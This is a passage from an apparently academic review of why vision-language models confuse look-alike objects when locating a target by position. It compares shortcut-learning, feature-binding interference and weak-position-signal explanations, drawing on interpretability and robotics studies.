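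The RAVEN picture puzzles are the closest parallel to overlap counting. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the model chooses the missing picture from eight options. Each wrong option differs from the right answer in one attribute. If the answer is a small black triangle, the wrong options might include a large black triangle, a small white triangle and a small black square. Most options are then small, most are black and most are triangles, so a model could find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute.

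Hu and colleagues showed that a network could do well on RAVEN by looking only at the answer options. Their corrected version, I-RAVEN, balances the values among the options, for example with four triangles and four squares. Networks that saw only these options did no better than guessing. Later networks have scored above 90 percent on I-RAVEN when given the full puzzle, so the shortcut did not reflect a permanent limit on what neural networks could learn.

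With robots, the shortcut is to rely on position and neglect the object itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements for a robot arm. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the models first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 attempts and to the moved object in 42.

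Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models mostly ignored the new request and reached for the place they had learned for that scene. The other three, all from the π family, usually reached for the place where the newly requested object had stood in training instead of where it was now.

During training, each object stayed in one place, so memorizing that place worked as well as finding the object in the image. A model can neglect any cue that its training data make unnecessary, so whether it neglects position depends on those data.

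More training data does not necessarily remove the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such shortcuts to a lack of variety within robot datasets and large differences between them, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation. If look-alike errors have the same cause, adding many photographs of distinct objects would help less than adding a much smaller number that show identical objects in different places.

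### Evidence that would establish a learned rule

The main objection to the shortcut explanation is that a model that reads position poorly would also choose look-alikes, so the errors alone do not show their cause. Lack of practice with coordinates in training does not distinguish the two explanations either, because it would tend to make a model both give coordinates little weight and read them poorly.

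The robot study shows that the same behaviour can have different causes. Both π0 and π0.5 usually returned to the object's old place. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the words naming the object to its new place in the image. This was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 but slightly below average in π0, so only π0.5 seemed to be locating the object.

To check whether π0.5 used that information, they blocked, one at a time, two routes through the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movement directly or through the parts of the image that match the object's name. By a strict count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 could find the object, but the remembered place usually overrode what it found. In π0, neither change produced reaches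 that clearly followed the moved object.

The shortcut explanation for look-alikes needs the same kind of evidence, showing that the model can use position even when it fails to do so. Two studies offer some support. Qwen2-VL-7B chose correctly between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" 98.3 percent of the time on a test by Kamath and colleagues that used photographs of two household objects. Assouel and colleagues also showed that swapping position signals inside that model changes its answers. But neither study required the model to match 3D coordinates to one of two identical objects.

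Models can also contain useful information without using it well. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of captions for the same image, one sarcastic and one that simply didn't match it. The model's internal scores ranked the sarcastic caption above the mismatched one about 90 percent of the time. But it answered correctly about both captions in only 13.4 percent of pairs, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Sarcasm has little to do with position, but the result makes it more plausible that this model encodes information its answers don't reflect.

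This explanation also requires evidence that changing the training data changes the rule. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models with 30,000 extra examples like those in HANS, and most of the models then did very well on the test. So the models could learn the right answers, but that many examples might have taught them grammar they had lacked.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT lacked a representation of grammar or had one but had not learned to use it for this task. If it had one, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others, whereas without one it would need many examples of each construction. They added about 400 sentence pairs with subject and object exchanged, equal to 0.1 percent of the training data. BERT's accuracy on sentences with relative clauses, which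 were not among the additions, rose from 33 to 83 percent.

Adding about 1,200 pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent across all the questions where word overlap gives the wrong answer, and ordinary test scores stayed the same. But BERT still did badly on passive sentences, which Min and colleagues suggest it may not have represented well enough to use. A vision-language model could have a similar mix of problems. It might represent left and right accurately but give them too little weight, and represent depth too poorly for any weight to help.

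Researchers can also create a shortcut deliberately, so that they know where it came from. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained robot models on one group of tasks viewed only from the left and another viewed only from the right. With the views swapped, one version of the model completed none of the requested tasks and often carried out tasks it had learned from that view.

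Retraining can also improve vision-language models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), training on artificial examples helped models avoid misleading patterns that were not in those examples. With position, however, retraining may improve the model's reading of it as well as its choice of rule. *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025) trained models on generated scenes and found that the models' internal representation of position became stronger. Better accuracy alone would therefore not show whether the gap in closeness had grown, wₚ had grown, or both.

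A convincing experiment would therefore measure how accurately the model represents position before and after a small amount of retraining. If retraining on a few hundred scenes with look-alikes side by side also improved the model's choices between look-alikes at different depths, while its representation of position stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it had learned not to use a cue it could already detect. If it improved only after many thousands of examples, and only on the kinds of scene it was retrained on, a poor representation of position would be the better explanation. The retrained model would also need to be tested on new arrangements, because fine-tuned models can fail outside the range they were trained on. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on look-alikes, so the shortcut explanation still rests mainly on the contents of training data and results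 from other tasks.

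## Second explanation: interference between objects that share features

According to the interference explanation, the errors come from the way the model stores objects. If the model uses the same internal code for the red of a cube and the red of a sphere, a search for the red cube also partly matches the red sphere, and the model may attach a colour or a position to the wrong object. Similar objects would then attract errors even if the model had not learned to favour attributes over position, and even if every training example had required position.

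### The binding problem

The idea comes from research on human vision. Different groups of brain cells respond to colour, shape and movement, so the brain has to combine these features, a task called the binding problem. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people detect single features, such as red or square, across the whole visual field at once, but must direct attention to one place at a time to combine them correctly. Without that attention, features can be combined wrongly. Someone who glances at a red square and a green circle may report a red circle, an error called an illusory conjunction.

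In one experiment, people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Each extra letter added about 29 milliseconds to their search time. When the target was a blue letter or an S, which a single feature distinguishes from the other letters, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds. On cards with just one letter, people recognised the green T as quickly as the other targets, so the extra time came from the other letters.

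Treisman and Gelade also found that people can detect a feature without knowing where it is. They briefly showed people two rows of coloured letters and asked which of two possible targets was present, and where. When the target had a unique feature, such as the colour orange, people who placed it far from its true location still identified it 68 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the target was a combination of features, such as a pink X, people who misplaced it this way did no better than guessing. A vision-language model with a similar failure to locate features would pair the colour of one cylinder with the position of another.

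### Errors in search and description

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues gave similar tasks to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models found a green circle among red circles every time, with up to 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was near 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. The number of objects alone cannot explain this drop, because the search for a green circle involved just as many. The prompts also told the models to describe every shape before answering, so describing the objects did not prevent the errors.

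Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to list everything in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They counted the **feature triplets** in each scene, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because two are green and two are triangles. A model that mixed up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, as the interference explanation predicts. But the researchers measured how far each list differed from the correct one, which counts forgotten objects as well as invented ones like the yellow X. The result therefore does not show how many errors were illusory conjunctions.

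The counting test is closer to the look-alike problem. Models counted most accurately when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurately when all the objects were the same. Identical objects differ only in position, as look-alikes do. But a model can count objects without knowing which features belong to which object, so the test shows that models have trouble keeping similar objects apart more than it shows that they have trouble binding features to objects.

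A further experiment gave each of a puzzle's three pairs of objects its own image, to reduce the opportunity for interference. GPT-4v's accuracy in listing all the features rose from 85 to 100 percent. This supports the explanation that objects in the same image interfere with each other, although each separate image also contained fewer objects.

If models form illusory conjunctions, they should sometimes report a target that is absent. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small Google models and 1,250 people. In one condition, the question was whether a picture of yellow circles and blue squares also contained a yellow square. With 256 objects, the models missed the yellow square in at most 9 percent of the pictures that had one, but reported it in more than half of those that didn't.

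Other conditions produced misses instead of false reports. When some distractors in a 3D scene were textured yellow cubes, the models often missed the plain yellow cube but almost never reported one that was absent. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, also found that nearly all of the models' errors were misses. A model's general tendency to answer yes or no therefore affects these results, so false reports alone are weak evidence of illusory conjunctions.

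Accuracy can also fall in crowded pictures even when the task doesn't require binding features together. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which quarter of a picture contained a circle larger than the others. When the circle was much larger, GPT-4o was right 83 percent of the time, regardless of how many other circles there were. When it was only slightly larger, GPT-4o averaged 43 percent and did worse as the number of circles increased. Size was the only feature that mattered, so difficulty in telling objects apart can by itself produce some of the same decline.

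Treisman and Gelade tested the effect of similarity alone by having people search for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. The ellipse resembled both kinds of distractor, as a green T resembles both brown Ts and green Xs, but finding it did not require combining features. The search was slow, but unlike in the search for the green T, the time did not rise by a constant amount for each extra item. The experiments on models do not separate similarity from binding as clearly.

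The newest models have largely overcome this kind of search problem. Wick asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 98 percent. When the red T was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, as it might if it checked letters one at a time. But Claude Opus 4.8 used only about five tokens in a typical trial, so long written reasoning is not necessary for success. If these models still use shared codes, the codes do not always cause errors.

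### Shared codes inside the models

A **compositional code** represents a red square by combining a code for red with a code for square, and reuses those codes for other red or square objects. A **conjunctive code** gives each combination its own representation, so the representations of a red square and a red circle share nothing. With eight colours, four shapes, two sizes and two materials, a conjunctive code needs 128 representations, while a compositional code needs 16. A compositional code also lets a model apply what it has learned about red triangles to other red objects.

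Campbell and colleagues argued that binding errors imply a compositional code, because a conjunctive code would leave no shared parts to mix up. They mainly tested commercial models whose internals they could not examine. Two studies from 2026 looked for compositional codes in open models.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of the same size as the one in the MATE breakdown. They showed it single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, each at 81 positions, then averaged the internal vectors for each combination and measured how similar the 16 averages were. If the model uses a compositional code, the averages for two letters that share a colour or a shape should be moderately similar, whereas under a conjunctive code they should be no more similar than those for letters that share neither.

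The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. A perfectly compositional code would also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, because both patterns treat each letter as identical to itself, so the second figure doesn't show that the code is partly conjunctive. The compositional pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 against 0.46), though its fit in Gemma 3 was much weaker.

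In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined whether this kind of similarity is associated with errors. They calculated a "concept vector" for each of 36 coloured shapes in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. To get the vector for a red square, they averaged the model's vectors for red squares at many positions and subtracted the average for all objects. Shapes that shared a colour or an outline had more similar vectors than shapes that shared neither.

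To check whether the models use these vectors, Savietto and colleagues removed the vector for one object and inserted another's. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. The swap succeeded in 78 percent of trials in Qwen2.5-VL and 75 percent in Gemma 3, but only 36 percent in InternVL2.5. The vectors therefore affect what the models report, at least in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3.

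Savietto and colleagues then asked the models questions such as whether a picture contained a purple heart. For each picture, they found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar distractors led the models both to miss targets and to report absent ones.

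These correlations make the effect of similarity look stronger than it is on any single answer, because Savietto and colleagues grouped the trials by similarity and compared the groups' average scores. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual trials. The pictures also ranged from ones where no distractor shared a feature with the target to ones where every distractor did. Much of the trend could come from the contrast between these extremes, which wouldn't show that finer differences between vectors matter.

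Another, simpler explanation for the trend is that similar objects are hard for any observer to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between people's and models' error rates across 18 search conditions, and point out that this could reflect how difficult the pictures are. People and models can find the same pictures hard without sharing a mechanism.

A second test by Savietto and colleagues provides some evidence against this simpler explanation. Models had to choose which of several coloured squares best matched another square. The similarity of the concept vectors predicted how strongly a model favoured its answer (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) better than the distance between the hues on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66). The models' representations therefore matter beyond the difference in hue. However, this test involved only colour, so it did not require any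 binding.

A compositional code can preserve information about which features belong together. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information the image encoder DINOv2 preserves. Each picture contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, and the researchers trained small networks to identify the combinations present from the encoder's output. The networks recovered 92 percent of the information from the vectors for individual image patches, but less than half from the single vector that summarises the whole picture.

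The language model in a typical vision-language model receives the patch vectors, so its errors may arise when it reads information that the encoder stored correctly. Huang and colleagues caution that a network trained for the purpose may recover information that the model itself cannot use. Qwen2.5-VL also uses a different encoder, which may preserve more or less information than DINOv2.

### How partial matches add up

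A small calculation shows how a compositional code can cause errors during reading. Suppose the vector for each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. All these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The model looks for a red square with the query "red + square", and attention scores each object by its dot product with the query, which counts the features they share:

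(red + square) · (red + square) = 2

(red + square) · (red + circle) = 1

(red + square) · (blue + circle) = 0

A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. If *n* distractors each share one feature with the target, the target's share is

e² / (e² + n × e) = e / (e + n)

where e is about 2.718. The table compares this with the target's share when the distractors have nothing in common with it.

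| Number of distractors | Each shares one feature | None shares a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 21% | 42% |
| 49 | 5% | 13% |

The target's share of attention falls in both columns because more objects compete for it, but the share is lower when the distractors have a feature in common with the target. If a conjunctive code gave an exact match a score of 2 and everything else 0, the right-hand column would apply to both kinds of distractor.

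The dot product here computes the same sum as the attribute part of the scoring formula, but the sum follows from the encoding itself, so the model does not have to learn a preference for attributes. If position is another part added to the vector, it adds another term to the sum. The weight of that term could be low simply because position makes up a small part of the vector.

The calculation also shows why a unique colour is easy to find. If the query is only "green" and all the distractors are red, any green in the information that attention gathers must come from the target, even if the target receives little attention. In a search for a red square, the distractors supply both red and square. With 49 distractors, divided about evenly between red shapes that aren't square and squares that aren't red, the gathered vector contains about 0.53 units of red and 0.53 of square. Without the target,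 50 such distractors would give 0.50 of each, a difference small enough for the model to miss.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found roughly this kind of attention in Qwen2.5-VL. They used pictures of 50 objects, in which about a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature. The researchers conclude that this interference causes the errors, but they did not compare attention between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. They also report that models trained to point to objects attended less to distractors.

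One result from Zhang and colleagues' search experiments does not fit the calculation. They replaced a third of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles, which share neither color nor shape with the target, a yellow square. This should have made the target slightly easier to find, according to the calculation, but the models made more errors. Feature triplets may explain this. A yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet, and mixing up their features could produce a yellow square. In this condition, the models did tend to answer that the target was present.

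Real models can also make attention more selective by increasing the differences between scores. If every score in the example were five times larger, the target would receive 75 percent of the attention instead of 5 percent when there are 49 distractors. Training could therefore reduce this interference without replacing the compositional code. Burden and colleagues found that 100 training examples substantially improved GPT-4o's ability to find a 2 among 5s, even in pictures with more digits than it had trained on. Their result does not show whether training changed the code or made attention more selective.

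### From partial matches to look-alikes

Making attention more selective cannot separate two objects with the same score. The target and its look-alikes always score the same in the list of a coordinates-only MATE question.

Objects that share only some attributes cannot explain most of Qwen2.5-VL's errors on these questions either. Most of its wrong choices were look-alikes, and partly matching objects leave the ratio between the target and the look-alike unchanged, as in the scoring formula. They could explain why the model sometimes chose an object with one mismatch. Interference could cause the look-alike errors only if it also affected the position signal.

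Blending is one way this could happen. In the earlier example, a large red metal cylinder has a blue look-alike, and the model needs the red one's position to find its entry in the list. If it searches the picture with the query "red + large + metal + cylinder", the red cylinder scores 4 and the blue one scores 3. The softmax gives 73 percent of the attention to the red cylinder and 27 percent to the blue one, so the position the model gathers is a weighted average, about a quarter of the way from the red cylinder to the blue one.

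The next table shows the effect of a single distractor of a different colour, by how many of the other three attributes it shares with the target. The last column gives the difference in closeness between the two objects when the model compares their listed coordinates with the blended position, which would be 1 for a perfect reading.

| Shared attributes | Attention on the target | Gap in closeness |
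|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 (look-alike) | 73% | 0.46 |

The position signal is therefore weakest when the distractor is a look-alike, which is also when the correct choice most depends on it. If position had a weight of 1.1 in the scoring formula, the model would choose the target 1.7 times as often as the look-alike, the ratio that Alonso and colleagues found. If the model read position perfectly, the same weight would give a ratio of 3 to 1. The weight of 1.1 was chosen to fit the result, so the agreement shows only that blending could produce errors at this rate.

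The example also depends on attention being fairly unselective. If the scores were five times larger, the red cylinder would receive 99 percent of the attention and blending would almost disappear. Whether Qwen2.5-VL blends positions this way is unknown, but Assouel and colleagues traced binding errors in similar models to failures in the position signals that link features to objects.

Interference might also occur in the text. Two entries in a MATE list can contain the same words for shape and material and the same number for size, so the model might attach one entry's coordinates to the other's name. Savietto and colleagues studied only the visual representations and acknowledge that representations of language may account for some of the failures.

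On MATE, Qwen2.5-VL made many errors when a combination of attributes identified the target. Interference can also account for these errors, which strict overlap counting cannot. If attention is spread over partial matches, the model should make errors on these questions too.

### Evidence that search tasks cannot provide

None of the search experiments used position as a cue to the target. Burden and colleagues asked where the target was, so position was the answer, and the model found the target by its size, colour or shape. A yes-or-no search cannot include a look-alike as a distractor, because a second purple heart would also make "yes" the correct answer to "Is there a purple heart?"

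The concept vectors have a related limitation. Savietto and colleagues averaged each vector over many positions, which removes most of the information about where the object is. Two look-alikes would therefore have the same vector and a similarity of 1. If the trend in the search results continued to that point, there would be many errors, but the experiment tested only distractors that differed from the target in colour, shape or both.

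The link between similar vectors and search errors is also a correlation. Replacing one object's vector with another's showed that the vectors influence a model's answers, but not that their overlap causes the errors. A direct test would use scenes in which two objects differ only in position, and reduce the overlap between their representations while leaving the position signals unchanged. If the model then chose the look-alike less often, interference would be a cause of the errors. If it chose the look-alike just as often, the weakness would more likely be in how the model reads or weights position.

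## Third explanation: position is read too poorly to decide

According to the weak-position explanation, the model uses position but often misreads it, so it relies on attributes, which it reads more accurately. Choosing a look-alike would then be a reasonable guess from poor information, and better position information would help the model more than a different rule.

### What an unreliable cue is worth

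Suppose a model reads an attribute such as shape correctly 95 percent of the time and position only 60 percent of the time (both rates are invented). When a reading of shape favours one of two objects, the odds that it is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A reading of position gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, show how much weight each cue deserves, because the log-odds of independent cues add up:

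attribute: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

position: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

Suppose one object matches every attribute but seems to be in the wrong place, while another seems to be in the right place but has the wrong shape. The evidence favours the matching object by 2.94 − 0.41 = 2.53, or about 13 to 1, so the model should choose it. Eight independent readings of position would all have to agree to outweigh a single reading of shape.

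The attributes fit the target and a look-alike equally well, so the model can only use its position reading to choose between them. A model that always chose the likelier object would pick the target 60 percent of the time, close to Qwen2.5-VL's 63 percent on MATE. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the model preferred attribute overlap to position.

The same two rates also roughly predict the rest of Qwen2.5-VL's choices. Suppose the model must read three attributes, and any misreading leads it to an object whose attributes differ from the target's. It would read all three correctly 86 percent of the time (0.95³) and choose the target in 51 percent of questions, a look-alike in 34 percent and some other object in 14 percent. Alonso and colleagues measured 52.0, 30.8 and 14.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence, because two adjustable rates can fit almost any three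 shares that add up to 100 percent.

The calculation also implies that a low weight on position indicates a shortcut only if the model reads position well. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If position readings are right 60 percent of the time, training pushes their weight towards 0.41, the correct weight for such a poor cue. A model that read position correctly 95 percent of the time but broke ties correctly only 60 percent of the time would be using a shortcut.

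### How a model finds the place

The most detailed evidence comes from a caption task that Assouel and colleagues gave to Qwen2-VL-7B. The model received a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and it had to complete the caption. This required finding the objects already mentioned, identifying the remaining one, and reporting its colour and shape.

The researchers looked for the parts of the network that carry out these steps. Each layer has many attention heads that work separately. For pictures of two objects, the researchers ran the model once normally and once with the objects' places swapped, then copied the output of individual heads from the second run into the first. If a head carries the missing object's position, the copy should make the model use the wrong position and repeat the object already in the caption. The heads that had this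 effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21.

In another test, the second picture had the same layout but a different missing object. The heads that made the model name this new object were mainly in layers 21 to 27. The model therefore locates the target before it retrieves the target's features.

The swapping test, which succeeded 93 to 99 percent of the time, supports this order. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys of patches at two places, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. This swapped the objects' position codes without changing their colours or shapes. The swap worked well in layers 21 to 28, where the model retrieves features, and much less well in earlier layers.

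A longer 2026 version of the study identifies an earlier step, in layers 12 to 16, where the model uses the colour and shape in the caption to look up where each described object is. Assouel and colleagues found the same three steps in seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In tests on realistic pictures of two coloured animals, changing the position codes at any of the three steps redirected the model to the other animal more than 79 percent of the time at the best settings.

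*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports that the codes for left, middle and right are arranged in that order inside three models, and that the main steps by which the models use these codes remain when distractors are added.

In the Qwen models, the codes mostly give an object's place relative to the other objects. Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a two-by-two block and moved the block around a three-by-three grid, so that one of the four was always in the central cell. The code for the object in that cell depended more on its corner of the block than on its place in the picture. This pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

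A relative code is enough to tell which of two look-alikes is further right. But to use it on MATE, a model would also have to sort the listed coordinates and match their order to the picture.

### Similar objects weaken the position signal

Assouel and colleagues then compared two versions of the three-by-three grid. In one, each of the nine objects had its own colour and shape. In the other, the objects were all the combinations of three colours and three shapes, so each shared its colour with two others and its shape with another two. The position codes were weaker when the objects shared features, both at the caption's words and at the last word, where the model chooses the missing object.

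To test whether weaker codes caused errors, the researchers averaged Qwen2-VL-7B's internal states for each target position over pictures with distinct objects. They then inserted this average at layer 18 while the model processed a picture whose objects shared features. Accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent on the three-by-three grid and from 59 to 70 percent on a four-by-four grid, closing about half the gap to accuracy on pictures with distinct objects.

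The 2026 version repeats the experiment on four other models but replaces only the outputs of the heads that select the target's position. The last column shows how much of the gap between distinct and shared features this replacement closed.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, cleaner codes | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3×3 grid | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
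| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4×4 grid | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

Better position codes helped every model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model closest to the one in the MATE breakdown, gained about 11 points, as much as any model in the table. But it also had the widest gap among the Qwen models, so most of its extra errors remained. The inserted codes were averages and may have been imperfect, especially in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which made many errors even with distinct objects. Some errors may also arise later, when the model retrieves features from the right place.

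Because the inserted codes always pointed to the correct position, they would help a model that encoded the target's position only faintly, but also a model that had confidently selected the wrong position. The experiment therefore shows that many errors arise by the time the model has selected a position, but it does not show what went wrong before then.

One plausible cause of the weak position signal is interference from similar objects. The model looks up each object's position by matching its colour and shape to the image patches. If some of its attention goes to other objects that share those features, as Haputhanthri and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL, the lookup can return a blend of the objects' positions. This would connect the second and third explanations, because interference would cause the errors by weakening the position signal.

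In the first version of their paper, Assouel and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why the codes were weaker. In the later version, they link the errors to interference during the position lookup. The comparison of pictures supports this link because only the objects' features differed between the two conditions.

If this account is right, position could be easy to read when the objects in a scene are distinct but hard to read when they share attributes, which is when it matters most. The account may apply even more strongly to look-alikes, which match on every listed attribute. The grids did not test this because every object in them had a unique combination of colour and shape.

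### Two sources of position information

A position signal could also be weak because the image encoder supplies too little information. To find where the signal comes from, Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an object's place in a row from its visual tokens. The classifier was almost always right. It also detected position in the background tokens, in strips above and below each object in a horizontal row.

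Swapping only the tokens that covered two squares did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but swapping the whole strips did. A model can therefore work out an object's position partly from the empty space around it.

When the researchers removed the encoder's information about order, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on three coloured squares fell from 100 to 60 percent. It stayed above the 33 percent expected from guessing because the language model produced its own weaker signal about order in its middle layers. In four of the five models, the encoder was the main source of this information and the language model was a backup.

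The exception was Pixtral-12B, which seems to build the order almost entirely in its language model. It answered 55 percent of the questions about coloured squares correctly, while the other four models scored at least 98 percent. This fits the idea that a poor signal from the encoder causes errors, although one model is not enough to establish it.

Cui and colleagues then tried to strengthen the signal in photographs by adding to every visual token the directions that the classifier used to recognise positions. They asked the model whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with both orders of the options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

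| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Errors corrected, best strength for each question | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all questions | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Errors corrected by random directions, one strength | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy when all questions were asked again | 70.9% | 53.6% |

The figures in the second row are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best for each question after seeing the results. The last row is the fairest measure of the benefit, because it uses one moderate strength and includes questions the model had originally answered correctly. Qwen2-VL-2B still improved by about 11 points, but Gemma-3-4b gained less than one point, because the change introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

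The method also worked for depth, one of the coordinates in MATE. On photographs of one object in front of or behind another, it corrected 76 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, while random directions corrected 27 percent.

These repairs show that position signals affect answers in photographs, but not that the original signals were too weak. Strengthening the signals could also help a model that read position well but gave it too little weight. The intervention adds the same directions to every token, so it is unclear how it would widen the difference between the signals for two places.

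The larger Qwen models made few errors for the method to correct. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 96.1 percent of its questions about the photographs correctly, and Qwen3-VL-8B 98.6 percent. A general inability to tell left from right is therefore unlikely to cause errors in models of this size. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads position poorly on MATE, the cause is probably the coordinates, depth or the similarity of the objects.

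### Selecting an object before sharpening its features

An error about position can affect everything the model does afterwards. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied how a question changes the visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They put the question before the picture so the models could use it while processing the picture's tokens. One question was which object was to the left of a blue square.

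A simple classifier predicted from an object's tokens whether the question was about that object. Its predictions were no better than chance in early layers but became accurate in the middle layers, so the tokens by then encoded the object's relevance. In later layers, the chosen object's tokens represented its colour and shape more strongly. The model therefore selects an object first and strengthens its colour and shape information several layers later.

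To test whether the mark affects the answer, Song and colleagues moved the mark from the correct object to another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always switched to describing the other object. In a separate test, they stopped the correct object's tokens from changing after a certain layer. This reduced the model's preference for the correct colour over the other object's colour, even when they held the tokens fixed only in the last layers.

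If a weak position signal put the mark on a look-alike, the later layers would sharpen the look-alike's features, and the model would clearly describe the wrong object. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers on MATE fit this pattern, because they are real values that belong to another object. But a shortcut or interference could also put the mark on the wrong object, so the order of the steps does not show why it ends up there. In Song and colleagues' synthetic pictures, no two objects shared a colour or a shape, and the model answered 99 percent of the position questions correctly.

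### Descriptions with more than one position

Longer descriptions show how models handle several position cues at once. In *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi (2025) used 12,586 descriptions of objects in photographs and had models draw a box around the described object. They compared these models with OWL-ViT, an object detector given only the name of the object's type.

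| Spatial relations in the description | Qwen2.5-VL | OWL-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| One | 71.4% | 60.5% |
| Two | 65.0% | 52.4% |
| Three | 62.8% | 55.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL did best with one relation and worse with two or three. The decline may mean it has trouble combining relations, but the pictures also became harder. OWL-ViT was never given the relations, yet its score fell by 15 points between no relations and two. Over the same range, Qwen2.5-VL went from slightly behind OWL-ViT to about 13 points ahead. This suggests that Qwen2.5-VL gets useful information from the longer descriptions, although some of it may come from attributes rather than position.

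Both systems also did worse when the picture contained several objects of a type named in the description. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 68.5 to 63.8 percent and OWL-ViT's from 59.7 to 51.3 percent.

In some errors, models use only part of the position information. One description refers to a baseball player to the left of a black helmet and to the right of home plate. Four of the five main systems, including Qwen2.5-VL, chose a player who was to the left of the helmet but not to the right of the plate, and the fifth gave no answer. Tumu and colleagues say that such errors often occur when the picture contains several objects of the same type.

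These models used position to some extent, since the player they chose satisfied one of the two conditions. They may have read the other condition poorly or given it no weight. On MATE, a model might similarly use the left-right coordinate but not depth. It would choose well between look-alikes standing side by side and guess when one stood directly behind the other. Its average could be about 63 percent even though it read one coordinate well.

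When a model's position signal is too weak to identify the right object, even a small preference for bright or central objects could determine which one it chooses. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that models often choose the wrong object from a group of similar ones and tend to favour objects that are large, bright or near the centre. In its example, a model asked for the leftmost of three red cubes may choose the middle one.

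### From grid cells to 3D coordinates

The main objection to this evidence is that the experiments do not use MATE's position cue. Finding a cell in a grid is easier than matching a 3D coordinate to a picture drawn in perspective. In the caption task, the model finds the position on its own, whereas in MATE it must convert numbers from the text into a place in the picture, or do the reverse. It could have accurate position codes for the objects and still fail at this conversion.

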